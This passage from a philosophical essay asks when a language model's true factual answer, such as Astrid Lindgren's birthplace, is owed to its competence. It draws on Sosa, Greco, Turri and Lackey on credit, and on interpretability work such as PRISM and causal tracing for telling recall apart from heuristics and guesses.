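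Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards the outputs on which the model wasn't trying and measures success on the rest. For the 321 obscure people, this could overstate the model's competence. Guesses are likely to change when someone rewords the question, so the procedure would discard most of them and keep the 34 recalled answers, all of them correct. The model would then seem excellent at stating where obscure people were born, although it can do so for only about one in ten. Harding and Sharadin do warn against ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. But the problem also comes from their notion of trying, which is stricter than Sosa's notion of an attempt, since his includes sheer guesses. Sosa's notion seems better for assessing aptness because it counts the wrong guesses.

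Harding and Sharadin also acknowledge that a behavioural test can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. For such cases, they suggest looking inside the model.

### Dependence and invariance

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, examine the internal workings of language models. On their account, a model is competent at a task to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the correct answer and on nothing else. For example, whether an English subject is singular or plural determines whether the verb is "crosses" or "cross", but it doesn't matter if a question mentions one orangutan or several when the task is to name a category that orangutans belong to.

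Davies and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa, two small models, now several generations old, that fill in blanks in sentences. They used 14 tasks, each built around one relation, such as being a kind of thing or being part of something. In one example, the model had to fill in "device" as the kind of thing a laser is. For each relation, they trained a probe, a small separate network that detects the relation from the model's internal numbers. They then altered those numbers slightly to change the probe's output, let the model finish its computation, and checked whether its predictions changed. The predictions should change when the altered relation is the one the task is about, but not when it is any of the other 13.

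The two models were almost equally accurate, averaging 0.3099 for BERT and 0.3094 for RoBERTa. But BERT had the higher competence score, 0.381 against 0.334, and was ahead on 12 of the 14 tasks. A model whose predictions changed under every alteration would score about 0.071, or one fourteenth. Across the tasks, differences in competence tended to accompany differences in accuracy (rank correlation 0.508), but the correlation fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.064). Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence may explain why earlier researchers found that small changes in wording so easily disrupted these models' performance.

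The scores are harder to interpret than the accuracies. If all 14 alterations count equally, a model whose predictions never changed would score about 0.93 without using the relevant relation. BERT and RoBERTa scored far lower, so altering irrelevant relations must often have changed their predictions. The models may have relied on those relations, or the alterations may have damaged other information as well, a risk that Davies and colleagues tried to reduce by keeping the alterations small. They also treated the other 13 relations as equally unrelated to each task, which they admit is a simplification.

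Later work has applied interventions to the steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task with no help, with the correct results of earlier steps supplied, and with false results supplied. Suppose we ask for the country where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born. If a model fails unaided but succeeds once we tell it that the author is Lindgren, its weakness is in identifying authors. If we tell it that the author is Tove Jansson and it answers "Finland", the false step has misled it. But if we tell it that the author is Selma Lagerlöf, who was also Swedish, it may give the right country while relying on the wrong author. Success after a false step therefore doesn't always mean that the model resisted the error.

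### Why benchmark accuracy does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score isn't sufficient for competence, because the model may have seen the questions in training or learned a shortcut that happens to work on them. Harding and Sharadin describe a study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT had to decide whether one statement follows from others. Much of its high score came from three simple shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples written to make the shortcuts fail.

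A high score isn't necessary for competence either. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which draws on Harding and Sharadin's account, distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). A model may fail to display a capability it has because, for example, a filter blocks the answer or the prompt suits a different model. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task because the format of its answers had changed and the scoring rule couldn't handle the new one. Most capabilities also have no benchmark, so a model can hardly need a high score to have them.

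### What a claim of competence must specify

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives a simple form for claims about a model's competence: the model has a certain capability over a certain domain of inputs. "The model knows where authors were born" doesn't have this form because it doesn't specify the domain. It also leaves out the system and the standard of success. A testable version might be about a particular set of weights, run without a search tool and with a program that always picks the most probable token. The claim would be that this system gives the correct country of birth for at least 90% of novelists who had an encyclopedia article before training ended, when someone asks in a single English sentence at the start of a conversation.

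The claim should also specify which changes to a question should affect the answer and which should not. Rewording the question should leave the answer the same, but substituting a similarly named novelist from another country should change it. The tester needs to fix all of this before seeing any results, or she could keep shrinking the class of novelists until the model passed. If the minor author never had an encyclopedia article, the claim doesn't cover her, and a model could pass the whole test without giving us any reason to think its answer about her came from the competence we tested.

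## When a true statement is owed to competence, and who shares the credit

Even a model that passed such a test could be right about a particular novelist by accident. Suppose a user asks it in which country the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born. The model wrongly takes the author to be Tove Jansson, who wrote the Moomin books. Jansson was born in Finland but wrote in Swedish, and the model wrongly places her birth in Sweden, so it answers "Sweden". This is true, because Astrid Lindgren wrote the book and was born there, but the model reached it through two errors that cancelled out.

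Cancelling errors hardly affect a good model's score. Suppose a model identifies authors correctly 95% of the time and recalls birthplaces correctly 95% of the time, and that errors at the two steps are independent. Both steps will then fail on one question in 400. If the errors cancel in a tenth of those cases, one answer in 4,000 will be right for this reason. In a weaker model, whose steps each work half the time, both fail on a quarter of the questions. If errors cancel at the same rate, they account for about one in eleven of its correct answers, leaving aside answers that come out right after a single error.

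Sosa (2007) describes an apt belief as one that is true because it is competent. The model's answer about Lindgren is true, and the model may well be competent, but the answer doesn't seem to be true because of that competence. Philosophers have explained this "because" in two main ways.

### Competence as the salient explanation

John Greco starts from how people pick out causes in ordinary talk. Every event has countless causes, and we mention only a few. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tiger wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building and the residents panic. Everyone names the tiger as the cause, even though the panic also depended on people's fear of tigers, because a tiger in the lobby is less normal than that fear. We also tend to pick out things we can control, so a teacher may explain a failed exam by the classes the student skipped.

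In *Manifest Failure*, Turri explains how Greco applies this to knowledge. A person believes the truth because of her abilities if they are an important and necessary part of the causes of her true belief, and if nothing else trumps them as an explanation. Abilities are the default explanation, since using one's eyes is an unremarkable way to get things right, but in a Gettier case something abnormal trumps them. For example, as a practical joke, Sarah's colleague Nogot arrives at work in a new Ford and tells her that it is his. Sarah concludes that someone in her office owns a Ford, and she is right only because Havit, a clerk on his first day, happens to own one. Greco holds that Sarah believes the truth because of Havit's car, not because of her good eyesight or her caution about whom to trust.

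By the same reasoning, the model deserves no credit for "Sweden". Two errors happened to cancel, and this is a far more striking explanation of why the answer is true than the model's general skill with authors and birthplaces.

But what counts as striking depends on who is asking. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio repeat Greco's example of a car crash that the police attribute to speeding and city planners to difficult traffic patterns. Both may be right, and Greco accepts that claims about knowledge vary with context in the same way. A developer might collect 500 questions on which a model's errors cancelled. Cancellation is normal in her collection, so she may instead be struck that the model understood that the question it answered with "Sweden" called for a country, while on other questions it named a town. Greco could reply that understanding the question is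 the wrong ability to consider, but then salience no longer decides the case. It would also be inconvenient if two people could examine the same run of the same model, reach opposite verdicts on whether the answer was apt, and both be correct.

### Success that manifests competence

Turri instead explains the link by manifestation, an option that Sosa mentioned in 2007 and has since adopted. Turri compares two accidents at a table. In one, a baby knocks over a glass of juice, and the glass breaks because it is fragile. In the other, someone knocks over a glass carafe, and a diner catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe stays intact because it is fragile, but unlike breaking, staying intact does not manifest fragility. So an outcome can happen because of a disposition without manifesting it. On Turri's account, a person knows something if her having a true belief in it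 manifests her cognitive competence.

He uses a microwave oven to show how this applies to double luck. An oven that heats a cup of water until it boils manifests its power to boil water. Now suppose the microwaves set fire to a badly insulated wire in the control circuit. The fire disables the part that generates the microwaves, which would normally leave the water unboiled, but it also spreads to the compartment and boils the water. The oven started the process that boiled the water, but the boiling does not manifest the oven's power.

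The two errors about Jansson follow this pattern. The model does not deserve credit merely because everything happened inside it, with no gust of wind or practical joker to interfere. The fire also started inside the oven, in one of its own wires. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio add that failures cannot manifest a disposition to succeed. Naming Jansson as the author and placing her birth in Sweden are both failures, so neither step manifests the competence it called for, and it is hard to see how the two together could.

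One could apply Sosa's original formula and say that the model's competence doesn't explain why the answer is true. Sosa granted that Sarah's competence helps explain why she has her belief but denied that it helps explain why the belief is true. Similarly, a carpenter's skill may explain why a house exists without explaining why it is abandoned. Turri agrees with the distinction but thinks it doesn't go far enough, because competence can explain why a belief is true and still leave the believer without knowledge.

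In his example, the evidence at a crime scene would lead a competent but not masterful detective to conclude that the murderer has a limp. Holmes has already worked out that the murderer is Dr Hubble, who has no limp. He sees how competently Watson is measuring footprints and, for that reason, decides to make sure that Watson gets it right. He kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson's belief that the murderer has a limp is now true because Watson was competent, but it isn't knowledge. In Turri, *Knowledge as Achievement, More or Less*, Apollo plays Holmes's part. Zeus has ordered him to guide Paris's arrow into Achilles's ankle if, and precisely because, Paris shoots competently, so the hit depends on Paris's skill but manifests Apollo's.

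A commercial product could treat a language model in the same way. Suppose a second program checks the model's printed reasoning and replaces the model's answer with a database entry only if the reasoning is careful. The user sees a true answer because the model reasoned well, but the answer's truth manifests the accuracy of the database. If the claim concerns the product as a whole, the product gets the credit, since the database is then part of the performer.

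### Errors that do not spoil the credit

Turri's account allows some steps to be wrong. Hans brings 100 copies of a handout to a talk, carefully counts 53 people and concludes that he has enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and Hans counted him twice. Turri holds that Hans still knows he has enough copies. His careful counting put him close to the right number, and any number close to it supports the same conclusion. Similarly, a model asked whether Lindgren was born before 1950 may recall 1908 instead of 1907, which is close enough for it to correctly answer yes. The errors about Jansson are different, because taking her to be the author of *Pippi Longstocking* brought the model no closer to the right country.

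Suppose, though, that the errors are systematic. Training has stored Lindgren's whole life under Jansson's name, so the model always names Jansson as the author of *Pippi Longstocking* and always gives her Lindgren's birthplace and year of birth. Taken one at a time, both steps are errors, yet the model will answer most questions about the life of the book's author correctly, and for a stable reason. It seems better to say that the model has the right facts under the wrong name and that its true answers manifest a competence, although this competence fails when someone asks where Jansson herself was born. A tester would have to ask further questions to distinguish this model from one whose errors cancelled by chance, since the two may go through identical steps on the original question.

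### Objections to manifestation

Turri treats manifestation as basic, leaving it undefined, and relies on our ability to recognise it from case to case. This works well for familiar objects such as ovens and glasses, but less well for language models. Nobody can tell from an answer whether it manifests recall, and our untrained judgment about the inside of a model is unreliable. A tester has to find out what process produced the answer before asking whether the answer manifests competence.

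Hetherington (2012) objects that requiring a belief's truth to manifest competence in effect requires infallibility, whereas Gettier posed his problem for people who think knowledge can be fallible. The objection is partly right, because a belief whose truth manifests competence cannot be false. But it doesn't follow that the competence is infallible. A cigarette lighter that works on one try in three still manifests its power when it lights. A model whose recall sometimes fails can likewise manifest recall when it succeeds.

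Sosa requires a competence to be reliable by the standards of its domain, but Turri points out that achievements in general need much less reliability. A baby's first two steps, for example, manifest an ability to walk that is still very unreliable. Similarly, the model in the earlier example had stored the birthplaces of only 34 out of 321 obscure people. It usually fails on such people, but its 34 recalled answers may still manifest what it has stored. A defender of Sosa would have to say either that these answers are not apt or that the relevant competence is narrower than "stating where obscure people were born". A success may also be apt when failure could easily have happened, as some philosophers hold about a traveller who happens to look at the one real barn among many fakes, but that concerns safety rather than reliability.

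Sosa also once held that a success is more apt if the competence behind it is more reliable. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio find this implausible. If two archers both hit the target at midday, the one who also shoots well in the dark is the better archer, but she deserves no more credit for her midday shot. Similarly, if two models both recall that Lindgren was born in Sweden, and one also does better on questions about obscure poets, we should trust that model more in general, but we needn't give it more credit for its answer about Lindgren.

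### Lackey's visitor

Many critics thought Sarah met Greco's conditions. Her eyesight and good sense are surely an important part of why she believes something true. Greco therefore suggested that a person's abilities must be the most salient part of the explanation. In 2007, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that this requirement rules out much of what people learn from one another.

In her example, Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He stops the first adult he sees, who knows the city extremely well and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes this without hesitation. It seems clear that he now knows where the tower is. But his belief is true rather than false almost entirely because of the stranger. Morris's abilities are not the most salient part of the explanation, so on Greco's stricter account he deserves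 no credit and does not know.

Greco could require only that a person's abilities contribute something to the success. Morris would then qualify for credit, since he had to hear and understand the directions, but so would Sarah. Lackey's dilemma is that any standard of credit strict enough to exclude Sarah also excludes Morris.

Lackey's less discussed counterexample is innate knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that if such knowledge exists, the most salient explanation of its truth will be natural selection or something similar, and the knower will deserve no credit for it. A language model resembles both of her examples. It depends on what other people found out, as Morris does, and it had no control over the training process that put the results into its weights.

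### Replies to the dilemma

Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, and that partial credit is enough for an apt belief. Morris's true belief mainly manifests the competence of the group of people who passed the information along. Similarly, when a quarterback throws a touchdown pass, the pass comes from his own competence, and he gets credit for his part in the touchdown, even though the touchdown manifests the team's competence more fully.

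Greco answers that several people may deserve credit for a cooperative success, even if some contribute less than others. In Turri's ice hockey example, a teammate's brilliant play leaves the goalkeeper and defenders out of position, and a player simply taps the puck in. The player contributed far less than his teammate but still deserves credit for the goal. For Greco, it is enough that a person's efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved". Turri finds this plausible but notes that it gives up the original solution, because Greco has yet to explain why Sarah's abilities are not appropriately involved. Turri suggests that abilities are appropriately involved when the success manifests them.

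Others give Morris credit for choosing his informant well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2021), in a section by Greco, points out that many intellectual abilities are social, such as judging whether a speaker is competent and sincere. This is a good reason to credit someone who asks a police officer and ignores a giggling teenager. But Morris stopped the first adult he saw, so he hardly chose. At most, he would have rejected an absurd reply, such as that the tower was in Milwaukee.

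Greco has also proposed that speaker and hearer sometimes act together, so that the hearer's knowledge is their joint achievement. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows where the tower is. If someone asked Morris for directions a minute later, Riggs thinks it would be wrong for him to reply, without qualification, that the tower is two blocks away. This seems too strict, because people pass on directions like this all the time.

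In 2009, Lackey replied that the dilemma returns for all of these proposals, because any notion of credit her critics adopt will either be substantial enough to exclude Gettier cases or not. But she treats credit as a single scale with an adjustable threshold, and on that scale Sarah should rank above Morris. She looked at the car, weighed her colleague's word and drew an inference, while Morris only listened. If Sarah lacks credit, it is because something broke the path from her competence to the truth and Havit's car happened to make her belief true anyway, not because she contributed too little. The path from the stranger's knowledge to Morris's belief was intact. This is why explaining credit by manifestation answers the dilemma better than explaining it by salience.

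It leaves open which competence Morris manifests. If half the people at the station had been practical jokers, he would have believed them too. Perhaps this competence requires a situation in which most strangers are honest, just as a driver's competence requires a usable road.

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio trace much of the trouble to the idea that credit is like a cake, so that a bigger slice for one contributor leaves less for the others. In their counterexample, Aino has promised to meet a friend at Shibuya station in Tokyo at noon. She knows the metro network is complex, so she leaves plenty of time. At her first station she can't work out the route from the maps, and she asks more than ten people for directions along the way. She arrives on time. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio think she deserves as much credit for keeping her promise as if she had found her own way with a map. But Aino's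 aim was to keep a promise, and asking for help was a sensible way to do it. It is less obvious that she deserves equal credit for knowing the route, and a model's statement of fact is closer to knowing the route than to keeping a promise.

### Authors, developers and model

Language models learn nearly everything they state from text that other people wrote. In an ordinary case, a model correctly recalls that Lindgren was born in Sweden. Biographers and encyclopedia editors established and checked the fact, and many others repeated it. Developers collected the text, filtered out some of the worst of it and trained the model on the rest. The model stored the link between Lindgren and Sweden and produced it in reply to a question.

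Dividing the credit by percentages would be arbitrary here. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio mention a long-standing objection from philosophers of science that different causes often have no common unit for comparing their contributions. If the answer would have been wrong without the biographers, and also wrong without the training, assigning 60% of the credit to one and 40% to the other makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

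It makes sense to ask which errors each contributor's competence prevented. If every biographer had placed Lindgren's birth in Norway, even a perfectly trained model would have answered "Norway". If developers had filled the training text with spoof biographies, the biographers' care would have been wasted. And if the model had confused Lindgren with Jansson, it could have answered "Finland" despite good sources and good filtering. One can also compare cases. The training text does not explain why only one of two models that learned from it answers correctly, but it does explain why the same training method produces a correct answer from one collection of text and a false one from another.

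By this standard, authors deserve the most credit for the truth of a plain, well-documented fact, because they discovered it and later steps could at best preserve what they found. A model deserves more credit when no single document contains the answer. For example, one page may say that Lindgren wrote *Pippi Longstocking* and another that she was born in Sweden. A model that combines these facts has taken a step that neither author took, though a small one.

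The credit for choosing good informants belongs mostly to the developers, because a model doesn't pick its training data. Training favours what many documents agree on, even when it is a popular mistake. Developers rarely check individual facts, but they can include encyclopedias and leave out junk. A model comes closer to judging informants when a search tool gives it several pages. If it reliably draws on the reference work rather than the gossip site, it has some of the social ability that Greco describes, and in this respect it does better than Morris.

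The model can still deserve some credit for a true statement when others share that credit. A pupil who remembers the capital of Australia gets credit for remembering it, although her teacher chose the book and a geographer wrote it. Pupils make an effort and models may not, but Sosa's kind of credit doesn't require effort, since it can also apply to a bridge.

Among the replies to Lackey, Sosa's idea of a competence seated in a group suits this arrangement better than joint agency does, if the group's members don't have to coordinate. Joint agency involves cooperation between agents who each do their part, but most authors wrote without any thought of a language model, and many wrote before such models existed. On Sosa's view, a true answer manifests the competence of a whole practice of research, publishing and training. Whether it also manifests a competence of the model depends on whether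 the model does more than pass the words along.

### Whether models only transmit

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models can transmit knowledge but cannot create it. Hila distinguishes reflective justification, which requires understanding the basis on which a claim counts as true, from reliabilist justification, which requires only a dependable source or process. On this view, only reflective justification produces knowledge, and models lack it for the information they produce. They reliably transmit information whose reflective basis other people established in advance. Hila's main worry is that if correct answers are always available, people may stop trying to understand why they are correct, and a society that relies on such answers may end up with fewer people able to check them.

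The argument supports giving authors the largest share of the credit for ordinary facts, since they had the evidence and the model has at most its result. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model deserves none. Sosa's basic level of knowledge doesn't require a view of one's own grounds, and reliable transmission can be a competence in itself. Similarly, people often remember that Canberra is the capital of Australia long after forgetting how they learned it, and we still credit them with remembering it.

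Nobody credits a telephone line when a caller tells the truth, even though the line transmits reliably. The line does the same thing whatever the caller says, so it can succeed only at transmitting clearly. A model does more, because it has to produce the right stored fact for a question whose wording may never have appeared in its training text. But it still resembles the line if it would have stored "Norway" just as readily had the texts said so. In that case, its competence explains why the answer agrees with the texts, while the competence of authors and developers explains why the texts were right. Human memory has the same limitation, so this is a reason to divide the credit, not to deny the model its share.

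Hila's phrase "in advance" also fits the answer about Lindgren's birthplace, but it fits less well when a model combines several records to work out something nobody had written down.

### What AlphaGo's win shows

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that this win had the essential features of an achievement, and that the achievement was directly attributable to the program. Kieval uses the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, in which an achievement is roughly a difficult process that competently brings about its result. Kieval stresses that systems like AlphaGo often succeed through novel and insightful processes that even their designers cannot follow.

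One move in the second game shows why crediting the program is attractive. The Prindle Institute reports that AlphaGo calculated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, and played it anyway. A researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, said the program "discovered this for itself". He had an interest in saying so, and his talk of the program's "introspection" is best taken loosely. But AlphaGo clearly wasn't repeating what experts usually do, and its designers could not have found the move from their own knowledge of Go.

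Part of this reasoning also applies to factual statements. Designing and training a system does not by itself earn people all the credit for its successes. AlphaGo's designers could not have beaten Lee, and a language model's developers could not answer most of the questions it answers. If AlphaGo can share the credit for its wins with its designers, then a language model can share the credit for its true statements with its developers.

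The difference lies in what the authors contributed. Somebody had already established where Lindgren was born, whereas AlphaGo's game had not been won in advance. AlphaGo's move was remarkable because a human was so unlikely to make it, but a language model is likely to say "Sweden" largely because so many people have written it. Recalling a famous author's country is also about as easy a task as a model can have, so on Bradford's account the answer would probably not be an achievement, however competently the model produced it.

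A success can be apt without being difficult. Turri uses "achievement" for any success that manifests competence, and even an easy putt can manifest a golfer's skill. Kieval's case for attribution therefore gives some support to crediting a model for plain recall, but it applies most directly to answers the model had to work out for itself.

### Attribution, praise and authorship

Credit in Sosa's sense is attribution, not praise, and Riggs uses the same distinction against Lackey. He holds that a true belief must be attributable to the knower to count as knowledge, but that she need not deserve praise for it. Morris doesn't deserve praise for believing a stranger, nor does a model for answering "Sweden".

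Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that we can fully separate credit from moral responsibility. Sosa connects credit with a kind of responsibility, and we normally praise and blame people only for what they are responsible for. They think it would be disappointing if a theory of credit had nothing to do with moral responsibility. If they are right, it would be odd to credit a model with a true answer while denying it could ever be responsible for anything. But they also report J. Adam Carter's comment that Sosa's assessments apply to lower animals, which we don't usually hold responsible. They take Sosa to think that credit is necessary for responsibility, though perhaps not sufficient. If it isn't sufficient, we can credit a frog with catching a fly, or a model with recalling a fact, without holding either responsible.

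Attributing a success to a machine also leaves open whether the success is valuable. Bradford thinks that achievements have intrinsic value because they exercise distinctively human capacities, and Kieval concludes that a machine's achievements might have no such value. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether superhuman machines undermine the value of what people achieve. One reason Karlan gives for asking is that Lee, when he announced his retirement from professional Go, blamed Go programs for sapping his will to play. The answer doesn't settle whether AlphaGo's win was attributable to AlphaGo.

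Authorship follows different rules from attribution or praise. Copyright protects an original work of expression, and *Causing Copyright*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that the law relies on an unstated theory of what it is to cause such a work, which ties the work to human agency in light of the law's goals. So a court ruling that a model did not author a paragraph would not show that the facts in it were right by luck. Someone can also deserve much of the credit for a truth without being the author of every sentence that states it. The biographer who established where Lindgren was born may own the wording of her book, but not the fact that Lindgren was born in Sweden.

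## Detecting how a model reached a true answer

To give a model credit for answering "Sweden", we need to know whether it recalled the fact, used a heuristic or guessed. Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method that collects examples of each route so that researchers can compare what happens inside the model.

### How PRISM sorts completions

PRISM uses prompts about seven relations, such as place of birth and citizenship, with at least five wordings for each. "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "Astrid Lindgren is originally from" would be two wordings for place of birth. For every wording, the researchers record the model's three most probable tokens.

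They first check that the answer is of the right type. The answer to a birthplace prompt should be a place, so they discard "the" and "a". For comparison, they collect generic text, in which the model isn't completing a fact. They use the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Benjamin later joined a number of", where the next word is neither capitalised nor a number.

They then check whether the model is confident. An answer counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five wordings. It counts as a guess if it appears for only one wording and the subject is obscure. For example, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", but no other wording produced that answer. Sonar Kollektiv comes from Berlin. Answers that appear for two, three or four wordings go into neither set.

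A confident answer may still come from a heuristic, and PRISM has filters for three such heuristics. The first catches answers that repeat part of the name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The second prompts the model for the countries or cities where the name is common and flags the answer if it is among them. The third replaces the name with "he", "she" or "it". If the model still gives an answer such as "Canada" a high probability, the prompt's wording alone may have suggested it.

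The researchers collected clear examples of a model using heuristics by asking about people who don't exist. They took names from an online generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that one of these invented people, Serok Nuvrome, was a citizen of Ukraine. It can't have recalled this, since there was no such fact to store.

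For exact fact recall, the researchers use real subjects. The model's answer must be correct and confident, and no filter may flag it. The subject also needs a popularity score above 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, because earlier work had found that models are more likely to recall facts about popular subjects. "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore" qualified for GPT-2 XL because Ong's popularity score was 1,418 and the model gave the same answer for seven wordings.

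The Lindgren example would probably not qualify, because a model asked where the name "Astrid Lindgren" is common is likely to include Sweden. PRISM would then discard the model's answer about her birthplace, even if the model had stored that fact. Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples of each route and didn't try to classify every answer. Passing all the tests is therefore fairly good evidence of recall, but failing one is only weak evidence against it. The tests are strict enough that GPT-2 XL passed them on only 191 facts.

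The filters also miss some heuristics. No filter flagged 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. For example, the model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. If she had been a real and popular philosopher, this answer could have passed for recall.

### A second look at 1,209 known facts

Earlier researchers had often treated a correct completion as a recalled fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a widely used collection of facts. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 of CounterFact's facts, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

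Their filters flagged 510 of these as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the sound of a name, and 20 because of both. The model was also unlikely to have memorised 365 facts with popularity scores below 1,000, and the filters had flagged 172 of those too. Only 478 facts, about 40% of the total, scored at least 1,000 and had no detected heuristic.

The 510 is a rough figure. A filter shows only that a heuristic was available, so the model may have stored some facts that it could also have guessed from the name. On the other hand, CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers couldn't check for lucky guesses, and the 478 may include some.

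Some of the prompts were poor tests of recall. If a prompt ends with "professionally plays the sport of ice", the model will answer "hockey" whoever the person is. Eight prompts contained "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the". The dataset counts "French" as correct, although it makes the sentence false. These answers aren't accurate, so they can't be apt.

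### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a model matter when it completes a factual statement. Most language models are transformers, which compute their answers in layers. At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers, called a state, for every token in the prompt. Attention updates each state with information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP updates each state without using the others. The prediction comes from the last layer's state at the final token.

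Causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "Astrid Lindgren was born in" as usual, and the researchers save every state. Suppose it gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.60.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Astrid Lindgren". The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, and the probability of "Sweden" falls to 0.05.
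3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, say the state at the end of "Lindgren" in layer 15, and let the model finish. The probability rises to 0.35.

The difference between the clean and corrupted runs, 0.55, is the total effect of the noise. The difference between the restored and corrupted runs, 0.30, is the indirect effect of the restored state. Restoring that state alone reverses about 55% of the noise's effect. The researchers repeat the restored run for every token and layer, and average the results over many prompts.

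Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, almost half. At that token, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late-layer states at the final token also had a strong effect, which was less surprising because the model makes its prediction from them.

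They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention then carries the result to the final token. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP so that the model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Such edits often worked, but later research, which Saynova and colleagues cite, found that tracing may not identify the best place to edit. A successful edit is therefore only modest evidence that the model stored the fact at that layer.

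### The traces of different routes

Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing separately on 1,000 examples from each PRISM category. Exact recall showed the pattern Meng and colleagues had described, with a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the final token mattered most. Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 gave similar results.

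Heuristics were harder to locate, because no single state was decisive in the tracing. The researchers' second method was to stop the final token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens. Blocking the subject's name reduced the probability of a recalled answer by about 80% and of a guess by about 40%, but had little effect on answers based on heuristics. They concluded from this, and from an analysis of which layers' outputs already contained the answer, that heuristic answers mostly come from late MLPs at the final token.

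This is plausible for a heuristic based on wording, which shouldn't need the name. But a heuristic based on the sound of a name does need it, and blocking the name lowered the probability of these answers only slightly. Perhaps information about the name had already reached other tokens. Saynova and colleagues say the small effects call for deeper analysis, so the internal evidence is weakest for the heuristic based on a name's sound, which is the one that competes with recall in Lindgren's case.

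They also averaged over a mix of 330 recalled answers, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average again peaked at the subject's name, although two thirds of the examples didn't show this peak clearly on their own. So an average over many correct answers can suggest that a model recalls facts even when it reached most of those answers in some other way.

To test whether the method could identify the route behind a single answer, the researchers trained a small network to predict an example's category from its tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. In the test on GPT-2 XL, it labelled 225 examples as exact recall, and 180 of them (80%) were. It also mislabelled 52 of the 250 recalled answers as heuristics. This accuracy is useful for comparing groups of answers, but an error rate of one in five is high for giving credit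 for a particular statement.

The network may partly have learned to detect whether a name is familiar, because all of the recall examples concern fairly popular subjects and all of the heuristic examples concern invented ones. A familiar name doesn't guarantee recall, since a model may recognize Lindgren's name and still use a heuristic to produce her birthplace. A better test would compare recall and heuristics for equally familiar people, but this is difficult to arrange because a model may be able to use both for a real person.

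The rest of the evidence has narrower limits, since all the prompts were in English and almost all put the subject first. The results also changed when the researchers chose low-probability answers, for which the final token mattered more. Page views are an imperfect guide to what a model has memorised, because a rarely read page may repeat facts that are common elsewhere in the training text.

### Newer models

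In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar pattern, in which early MLPs at the end of the subject's name matter most. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention in the earliest layers seemed to contribute more.

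The Qwen result depends on the method. When Choe and colleagues left one layer's attention output in its corrupted state, the effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights fell by only about 8%, compared with 84% when they did the same to an MLP. Attention looked important again when they switched off its output in five consecutive layers. They suggest that information can get around a single blocked attention layer.

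Early attention may also do something other than retrieve facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar effect in GPT-J, an older model, and attributes it to the model combining the several tokens of a name. If so, blocking early attention would disrupt recall by making the subject unrecognisable, even if the facts are retrieved elsewhere. Choe and colleagues also used correct completions from CounterFact, so their averages may mix recall with heuristics.

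The two sites also appear in masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four of these models and found one important site at the end of the subject's name, mostly in MLPs, and another where the answer appears, mostly in attention.

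Whether a model stores a fact in attention or in an MLP doesn't affect whether its answer is apt, just as it doesn't matter to the aptness of an archer's shot where in her brain her skill is. It does affect detection, because a peak that indicates recall in GPT-2 XL may not do so in a Qwen model. A tester would therefore have to calibrate the method for each model family.

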